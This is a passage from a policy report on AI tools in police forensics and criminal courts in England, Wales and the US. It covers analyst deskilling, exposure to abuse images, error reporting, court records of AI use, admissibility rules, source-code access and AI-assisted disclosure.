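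Medicine provides some fairly direct evidence of lost ability. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The drop is large and unlikely to be chance, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed. Some of the drop may also have been inattention, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

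Pilots seem to lose some abilities faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when the pilots rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments.

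Neither study involved forensic staff, so the evidence that forensic analysts would lose skills is indirect, but the risk is plausible enough to justify modest precautions. If the findings on pilots apply to analysts, practice should concentrate more on reasoning, such as deciding where on a phone to look or working out how a file got there, than on operating the equipment.

Regular unaided casework is the obvious precaution, and the time it takes is easy to estimate. Suppose a tool cuts the examination of a phone from six hours to three, and an analyst handles 200 phones a year. Doing 20 of them without the tool takes 60 extra hours, or eight working days, so the unit still saves 540 of a possible 600 hours. If somebody runs the tool on those 20 phones afterwards, the unit can see what the analyst and the tool each missed, and the suspect and the victim lose nothing.

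New analysts need more than this, because they learn on routine phones. If software takes all of those, trainees start on the difficult ones. A unit could reserve 100 routine phones for each trainee's first year. Each phone would take three extra hours, plus half an hour of a supervisor's time, for a total of 350 hours, or about 47 working days. Practising on closed cases takes less time and doesn't delay anyone's investigation, but it doesn't teach trainees to deal with investigators, which they also have to learn.

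Managers have to set aside time for unaided practice before they count the savings. The government estimates that better redaction tools and processes alone could save the equivalent of 550 full-time staff a year if every force adopted them. A force that has already assigned the saved time to other work will treat unaided practice as inefficiency.

A laboratory can also measure skill loss directly by testing its staff every year without the tool. It needs to hold the first test before it introduces the tool, to have a baseline for later results.

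### Less exposure, or more concentrated exposure

Analysts who examine child-abuse images have strong reasons to want automation. Ng and colleagues cite research by Noreen Tehrani that found more anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress among forensic investigators than among other police staff. One of Ng and colleagues' interviewees knew a colleague who held rosary beads while grading images. Several interviewees expected AI to help by removing the need to grade images by hand.

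Whether software reduces an analyst's exposure to abuse images depends on what it does. Take the earlier example of two devices holding 200,000 images, of which 400 are relevant, and assume that all 400 show abuse. An analyst who viewed every image for two seconds would take 111 hours and see between three and four abuse images an hour. With the classifier at its middle threshold, the analyst views 4,372 images in under two and a half hours and sees 380 abuse images, or about 156 an hour. The total for this case hardly changes, but the analyst starts the next case on the same day, so exposure over a week could be many times higher.

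Triage software therefore speeds up the work but doesn't make it less distressing. Analysts see fewer images only if the software also grades them and analysts view only a sample, or if nobody has to look again at images that police have already identified. Even then, the remaining images will be the ambiguous and new ones, which are likely to be the hardest to deal with. Ng and colleagues' interviews don't show whether the total number of images or the concentration of difficult ones does more harm, so a unit should track both.

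Some protections take few resources, since existing tools can play videos without sound by default and prompt analysts to take breaks. Limiting viewing to two hours a day is harder, because the unit needs more trained people or must accept a longer queue, but it also gives analysts time for unaided work on other kinds of case. Ng and colleagues recommend regular face-to-face psychological assessments and letting staff refer themselves for help. One interviewee thought forensic units were good at helping staff after they had been harmed but bad at preventing the harm.

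### Errors, near misses and reluctant staff

A near miss is an error that somebody catches before it affects a case. Near misses are usually much more common than harmful errors and reveal the same weaknesses, but an analyst who corrects a false match and moves on leaves no record of it. A report needs to take two minutes to write and include the item, the tool version, what the tool got wrong and how the analyst noticed. The quality manager can then look for patterns, warn other users and decide whether to re-examine past cases.

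People report more mistakes when it is safe to do so. US pilots send near-miss reports to NASA, which removes their names, rather than to the regulator that could discipline them. A police force can copy part of this by promising not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly. It can't promise to keep the error itself secret, because the defence may be entitled to know about it. A force should expect the number of reports to rise at first. If staff use a tool heavily but report no errors, they have probably stopped looking for them or stopped telling anyone.

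Staff who resist a tool may be reporting a fault in it. The analysts in Ng and colleagues' study distrusted AI partly because they didn't know its success rates. One feared that a classifier trained on images of white children would fail to recognise the abuse of black or brown children. A unit can test both the success rates and whether the classifier fails in this way. Another analyst correctly pointed out that automated tools confirm that a file is present but don't explain how it got there. Accreditation had also added to the analysts' workload, in one account turning a 30-minute job into a two-hour one, so a new tool can mean more work for the people it is supposed to help.

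Other objections are weaker. An analyst may dislike having their work checked, or may have written the tool off after one absurd mistake. A manager can tell weak objections from strong ones by asking the analyst what test result would change their mind, and then running that test. If the tool passes, the analyst should use it. Reluctance is also reasonable where analysts are personally liable for the errors of software they had no part in choosing and can't test.

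### National coordination in England and Wales

Few forces can do all this alone, and national bodies have gradually taken on parts of it. Under the NPCC's 2023 covenant, forces' use of AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. The NPCC has since added a playbook and a checklist to help forces apply these principles.

PoliceAI has £75 million over its first three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). That is about £580,000 a year for each of the 43 forces. Its laboratory will test and adapt commercial and open-source models, so that forces don't each have to. It will also help forces with set-up costs, training and purchasing. Besides its evidence pilots, its first-year priorities include safeguards for Copilot and trials of transcription and translation tools.

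According to the factsheet, PoliceAI won't run models for daily police work, judge whether using a tool is ethical or decide what to do with an output. Those responsibilities stay with chief officers. Thorne describes how PoliceAI's head asked forces to pause some uses of AI in court papers. The decision to comply was presumably theirs. The factsheet doesn't list a shared system for reporting errors among PoliceAI's functions, which seems a serious gap, since a near miss in one force is relevant to every other force using the same software.

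PoliceAI also has to promote the rapid adoption of tools and assess whether they are good enough, and these aims will sometimes conflict. Its director answers to the College of Policing, which answers to the Home Secretary, who wants the technology in use. The police technology watchdog announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) may provide a more independent check once it exists.

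PoliceAI's public register is supposed to show what each tool does, why police use it, what the risks are and how forces reduce them. The government expects every chief constable to contribute and has promised to act if they don't, although forces will probably be able to withhold what they could withhold under freedom of information law. According to the UK government, the first version was being developed with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, and was due by the autumn. News outlets had not reported its publication by early December 2026, though a version could have gone online without publicity. Police Professional reports that the PROBabLE Futures team spent a year mapping the tools because no single source listed them, which shows why a register is needed. To help with responsibility as well as transparency, each entry should also name the post that owns the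 tool and give the date of its last test.

On 25 November 2026, the parliamentary Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) invited evidence on how police use technology, what stops them using it better, and what safeguards and governance they need. Submissions close on 3 February 2027. The committee will also consider the government's plan to buy technology centrally through a new National Police Service. Ministers complain that police waste money by buying it "43 different ways", according to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry*. However, the committee notes that earlier central attempts to modernise the Police National Database were abandoned because they did not meet standards for time, cost and quality.

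The United States, by contrast, has about 18,000 police agencies, many with only a handful of officers, and most choose their own software. This let Anchorage drop Draft One without waiting for anyone else, and it limits the effects of a bad choice to the agency that made it. But a department of ten officers can't test a language model or negotiate with a large supplier, so it mostly has to trust the sales material. Testing nationally and deciding locally would combine the strengths of both systems, and England and Wales are close to this on paper. For it to work, each force needs an owner who can understand PoliceAI's test results and a chief officer who is willing to reject a tool.

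## Recording and explaining the machine's part in court

Even a well-chosen tool causes trouble at trial if nobody can show what it did in the case. A defence lawyer may ask whether anyone used AI, what went into it, what it returned, whether anyone checked every claim against the original evidence, and whether anyone added, removed or altered anything. Thorne lists these questions and warns that asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't settle them, because the model may generate a new explanation when asked. The analyst therefore has to make the record while doing the work.

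### A record made as the work is done

Suppose a shop camera films a robbery and police search their custody photographs for the robber's face. The case is invented, but the record might look like this:

| The lawyer's question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Did anyone use AI, and for what? | Search software found candidates among 2 million custody photographs. A program from another developer scored one pair of faces. |
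| Which versions and settings? | Search version 4.2, returning 20 candidates with scores hidden. Comparison version 2.1, threshold 0.80. |
| What went in? | A still from 14:32:08 on 6 May, which Examiner A brightened. Both copies are on file with their hashes. |
| What came back? | Twenty candidates, with the suspect third. The comparison program scored the suspect's photograph at 0.74, below the threshold. |
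| Who judged it, and in what order? | Examiner A noted the robber's features at 10:05, before seeing any candidate, and recorded "moderate support" for a match with the suspect at 11:20. The comparison score appeared at 11:22. Examiner B, who knew neither result, recorded "limited support" at 15:10. |
| What changed? | Senior Examiner C read all three results and reported "limited support", because a hood hides the hairline and one ear. |
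| What is missing? | Examiner A ruled out 17 of the other 19 candidates but not the remaining two. Nobody used the footage from a second camera, which was out of focus. |
| How reliable is the procedure on such images? | In a test on 200 pairs of lookalikes from similar footage, it wrongly reported support for a match in six. |

A summary could easily omit the two candidates whom Examiner A couldn't rule out, but the defence would want to know about them more than almost anything else in the table.

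Software can record the versions, settings and times, so examiners need to write only their opinions and reasons. For a language model, the record must also include the full instruction, every draft, and each step an agent took. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the version used may no longer be available by the trial, and the saved output will then be the only evidence of what the model produced.

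Two English appeals in 2026 depended partly on what people had typed into a chatbot. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes R v Gibson, in which an officer uploaded a victim's interview to Copilot, asked for the "most impactful victim personal statement possible" and said the goal was the highest sentence. A reader who had not seen that instruction might have taken the result for the words of an eloquent victim. The court called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and held that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. It rejected this ground of the offender's appeal against sentence because the sentencing judge had relied only on facts the victim had given in the interview, so the statement had not lengthened the sentence.

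In the other case, R v FGD, a witness had used a chatbot to rehearse answers to likely cross-examination questions. The trial judge halted the case. According to Mondaq's *Your Witness, Or The Chatbot's?*, the appeal court decided that a fair trial could still be possible with safeguards such as disclosure and directions to the jury. It noted that there was a clear record of the exchanges and that the witness had given an account years before the coaching.

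When a police force keeps everything, prosecutors have to review the extra drafts. But deleting drafts to save them time leaves the force without its best answer to an accusation that someone shaped the evidence.

### Wording the report

Here is a misleading way to report the comparison:

> Facial recognition software identified the man in the footage as the suspect, and an examiner confirmed the match.

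The search software identified nobody. It returned 20 people and ranked the suspect third. "Confirmed" makes the examiner's opinion sound like a check on a finding, and the sentence omits both the weaker second opinion and the low score. A better version is longer:

> Software searched 2 million custody photographs and returned 20 candidates, with the suspect ranked third. Before seeing any score, one examiner found moderate support for the suspect being the man in the footage. A second examiner, who did not know the first examiner's finding, found limited support. A separate program scored the pair below the laboratory's threshold for a match. In the laboratory's opinion, the images give limited support for a match. The first examiner could not rule out two other candidates. In a test on 200 pairs of lookalikes from similar footage, this procedure wrongly reported support for a match in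 six.

An investigator who wants one line can have "The comparison gives limited support for a match and does not identify the man by itself."

An error rate measured on randomly paired faces, rather than lookalikes, would make the laboratory seem more accurate than it is. Six errors in 200 is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 6.4%.

Readers will be tempted to turn a 3% error rate into a 97% chance that the suspect is the robber. This mistake is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose the procedure reports support for 80% of true matches. A report of support is then

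0.80 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 27

times as probable if the two images show the same man as it is if they show lookalikes. If the other evidence gave the suspect a 1% chance of being the robber, the odds would rise from 1 to 99 to about 27 to 99, a chance of roughly 21%. With strong independent evidence, the same report could take the chance close to certainty. The examiner should therefore give the error rate and leave the rest of the evidence to the court.

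Little of this is new for expert witnesses in England, because the Criminal Procedure Rules require an expert's report to name whoever carried out each test and to summarise any range of opinion. An examiner who treats the software's result as one of the opinions in that range will get most of the report's wording right.

### Rule 702 and the stalled Rule 707

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. States have their own rules, and some instead require that scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method.

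United States v. Gissantaner (2021) shows how Rule 702 works for DNA software. Michigan analysts ran STRmix, a probabilistic genotyping program, on DNA from a gun. The program attributed about 7% of a three-person mixture to the defendant and gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge excluded the result as unreliable, but a federal appeals court reversed, citing validation studies, peer review and low error rates. The dispute was largely about whether the program could be trusted with so small a share, which is a good argument for testing software on samples as difficult as those it will be used on.

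Rule 702 applies when an expert uses AI to reach an opinion. It doesn't clearly apply when AI output is offered as evidence without an expert, for instance through an employee who ran a face search without knowing how the system works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the standards for experts. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Some called it premature because there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

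Many also thought the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad. The committee's revised draft would cover only AI and require notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to hear from technical experts before publishing the revised draft for comment. Its parent committee took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) reports that the expert session was scheduled for 15 October. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

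A laboratory can still use the draft's explanatory note as a checklist. Under it, a judge would consider whether the training data suited the population in the case, whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, which records it keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent testers and the other side have access. Judges could already ask all of these questions under Rule 702.

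### Confronting a witness that is software

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In Smith v. Arizona (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had violated this right when one forensic expert told the jury what another analyst had found. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules surveyed later cases and found lower courts split on whether an expert may still rely on an absent colleague's report without disclosing it, though most seem to think an expert may not. A laboratory should therefore expect to send the examiner who made the judgement to testify, rather than a manager who read the file.

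Courts generally don't treat software as a witness. In United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map pin placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. In People v. Wakefield (2022), New York's highest court rejected the argument that the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, was a witness whom the defendant had a right to confront. The program's developer, Mark Perlin, had testified, so the defence could question him.

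That reasoning leaves a gap when no developer testifies, as will usually be the case with a commercial classifier. Nobody can cross-examine software, but the defence can rerun it with one thing changed, which it can't do with a human witness. If an analyst told a DNA program to assume three contributors, a defence expert can try four. The right to rerun the tool may help a defendant more than the chance to cross-examine one of the supplier's employees.

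Admissibility rules also don't apply to many face searches, because prosecutors don't offer the search as evidence but call a witness who picked the suspect out of a line-up. In State v. Arteaga (2023), New Jersey investigators found no match in their own system, so they sent images to the New York police, whose search produced a possible match. Witnesses then chose the defendant's photograph. A state appeals court ordered prosecutors to hand over information about the software, its error rates, the image and any edits to it, the other candidates and the analyst's training. An examiner who had kept the record described above could supply most of this information within a day.

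### Secret source code

Suppliers often refuse to let the defence read a program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. They argue that the code is a trade secret competitors could copy, that tests on known samples measure accuracy better than reading the code does, and that a full reading is impractical. In State v. Pickett, a New Jersey murder case, Perlin estimated that reviewing TrueAllele's 170,000 lines at ten an hour would take about eight and a half years.

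Defendants answer that a program may not work as described in published accounts, and that suppliers took part in many of the validation studies. Tests can also miss a fault that appears only with unusual data. The history of New York City's own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, supports the defendants' argument. After a federal judge allowed a defence expert to read its code in 2016, the expert found a function that dropped some data from the calculation. The laboratory had not described this function in its published account of the method. It maintained that its results were sound, but outsiders could not have debated the point until someone read the code.

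Courts have differed on whether the defence must have access to the code. In 2021 the appeals court in Pickett ordered access to the code and development records under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. A year later, in Wakefield, New York's highest court upheld a conviction although the defence had never seen the code.

Independent testing is the obvious middle course. A body with no stake in the program's sales would test it on samples with known answers and publish the error rates, and defence experts would get a licence to rerun it on the evidence in their case. If the testing or the rerun raised a specific doubt, the court would order access to the relevant code under a protective order.

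But the defence may not know what to suspect until somebody has read the code. An independent reviewer should therefore read the whole of any program that will produce evidence before hundreds of cases depend on it. Doing this once would cost far less than a separate dispute in each case. For neural networks, such as face recognition software, testing is even more important relative to reading the code. Their behaviour comes mostly from millions of numbers learned in training, and the code that runs them reveals little about which faces they confuse.

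### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, the party relying on a computer's output had to prove that the computer was working properly. Now that party has to prove it only if the defence can show that the software may have malfunctioned, according to EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses. But a defendant without access to the system can seldom show this. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters over shortfalls in accounts produced by its faulty Horizon software, and in 2024 Parliament quashed their convictions.

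The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for evidence on the presumption and closed that April. The ministry does not appear to have announced a decision since. According to EWI's summary, it wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records.

PROBabLE Futures told the ministry that the presumption is outdated now that police use probabilistic systems with uncertain outputs. A more basic problem is that the presumption concerns malfunction, and a tool that makes judgements can be wrong without malfunctioning. Making prosecutors prove that their software was working properly would have helped the sub-postmasters, but it would do little for someone whom a properly working face search returned because they look like the suspect. For these tools, a reformed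 rule should require the party relying on the output to show the tool's error rate on comparable material.

### Letting software look for what helps the defence

Software could affect the most trials through disclosure, because disclosure determines what the defence finds out. Investigators must pursue reasonable lines of inquiry whether they point towards or away from a suspect.

Jonathan Fisher KC's independent review, published in March 2025, made 45 recommendations for handling disclosure in cases with huge volumes of data. The government responded in July 2026 in the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026). It accepted 35 of the recommendations, including proposals to legislate for AI in disclosure, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026). The government will also amend the code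 of practice so that officers and prosecutors can use technology to find relevant material and flag what may meet the disclosure test. The defence law firm Peters & Peters, in *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026), reads this as the first official approval for prosecutors to identify material without any human review. According to the Home Office's summary, Fisher wanted the tools to stay "always under human control". Both descriptions could fit a process in which people control the search but do not read the material it rejects.

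The argument for using software rests on the volume of material. The average fraud case contains more than four million documents. At a minute each, reading them would take about 67,000 hours, or around 40 years of one person's work. Nobody reads them all, so the alternative to AI is keyword searching and partial reading, which also miss things. The government also cites more than 532,000 hours that officers spent in 2022/23 preparing disclosure material and case files for investigations that prosecutors later dropped. That figure supports AI less than it seems to, because earlier advice from prosecutors would have saved some of the same hours.

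The case against the software is that it may find what the police asked for and overlook what would help the defence. To use invented figures, suppose that 2,000 of the four million documents meet the disclosure test. Reviewers using keywords find 80% of them and miss 400, while the software finds 95% and misses 100. If the software misses the one email that supports an innocent explanation, and the reviewers would have found it, the defendant would have been better off with the reviewers.

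Police usually run the first search before they know the defence case, so it is likely to miss some relevant messages. A message reading "still at work, home by nine" looks irrelevant until the defendant claims to have been at work. Police should therefore repeat the search once they know the defence case. A separate review, by Sir Brian Leveson, recommended letting the defence propose search terms, subject to a judge's decision, and see the results. The government accepted this recommendation only "in principle".

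Fisher wanted Crown Court prosecutors to certify in each case that any AI tool was correctly configured and competently operated. The government declined, citing concerns from "operational partners" about personal certification, and preferred assurance across whole organisations. An officer might understandably hesitate to vouch for a supplier's model, but an organisation's assurance can't show that someone chose the right date range in a particular case. The prosecution could meet both concerns by serving, with the schedule, a short record of the tool's version, the instructions, the threshold, the sources the tool could not read, and the result of a random sample from the material it rejected.

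With that record, a defence team that suspects a miss would also know what to ask for and from whom, a question Peters & Peters raise. A small legal aid firm may not have the expertise to use this information. *Response from Temitope Lawal and Marion Oswald* warns of a two-tier system in which wealthy defendants hire firms with good AI tools and others go without.

Nobody yet knows whether the benefits of AI-assisted disclosure outweigh its risks. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice affected the people whose cases went through them, and evaluations relied on staff's own reports of time saved. In principle, AI-assisted disclosure is worth using in the largest cases, provided that somebody measures its recall for helpful material separately and the defence can search the material too. It is unnecessary in a case with one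 phone and 3,000 messages, because an officer can read them all.

### Mock trials

We can mostly only guess how a jury would treat all this. PROBabLE Futures has designed two mock jury trials to find out, and Northumbria University's *Pathbreaking mock trials to test how AI evidence affects justice* (2026) announced that the trials would cover Scotland as well as England and Wales. The project has held the first, but no findings had appeared by early December 2026. According to Chen in *AI in Court*, the High Courts in New Zealand have hosted a similar series with real judges and senior lawyers.

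The material PROBabLE Futures has published comes from a workshop where specialists in policing, law, psychology, linguistics and AI criticised the scenarios beforehand. The most common point was that the weakness in a case usually lies in the process around the tool, such as how police gathered the evidence or what they disclosed. The organisers had expected hard questions about algorithms instead. A jury focused on how the AI works might not notice that the investigation was inadequate.

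The specialists were more comfortable with transcription, which anyone can check against the recording, than with object recognition based on a witness's description. Several thought a tool's credibility would depend less on its sophistication than on whether a lay person could understand what it did and how far to trust it. They also warned that jurors may invent explanations for gaps, such as missing camera footage, so the prosecution should explain any obvious gaps.

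These are informed opinions about juries rather than observations of them. Two mock trials can show which explanations confuse people, but not how often a real jury would make a mistake. To estimate that, researchers would need many juries to hear the same case, some with the misleading sentence about the face match and some with the better one.
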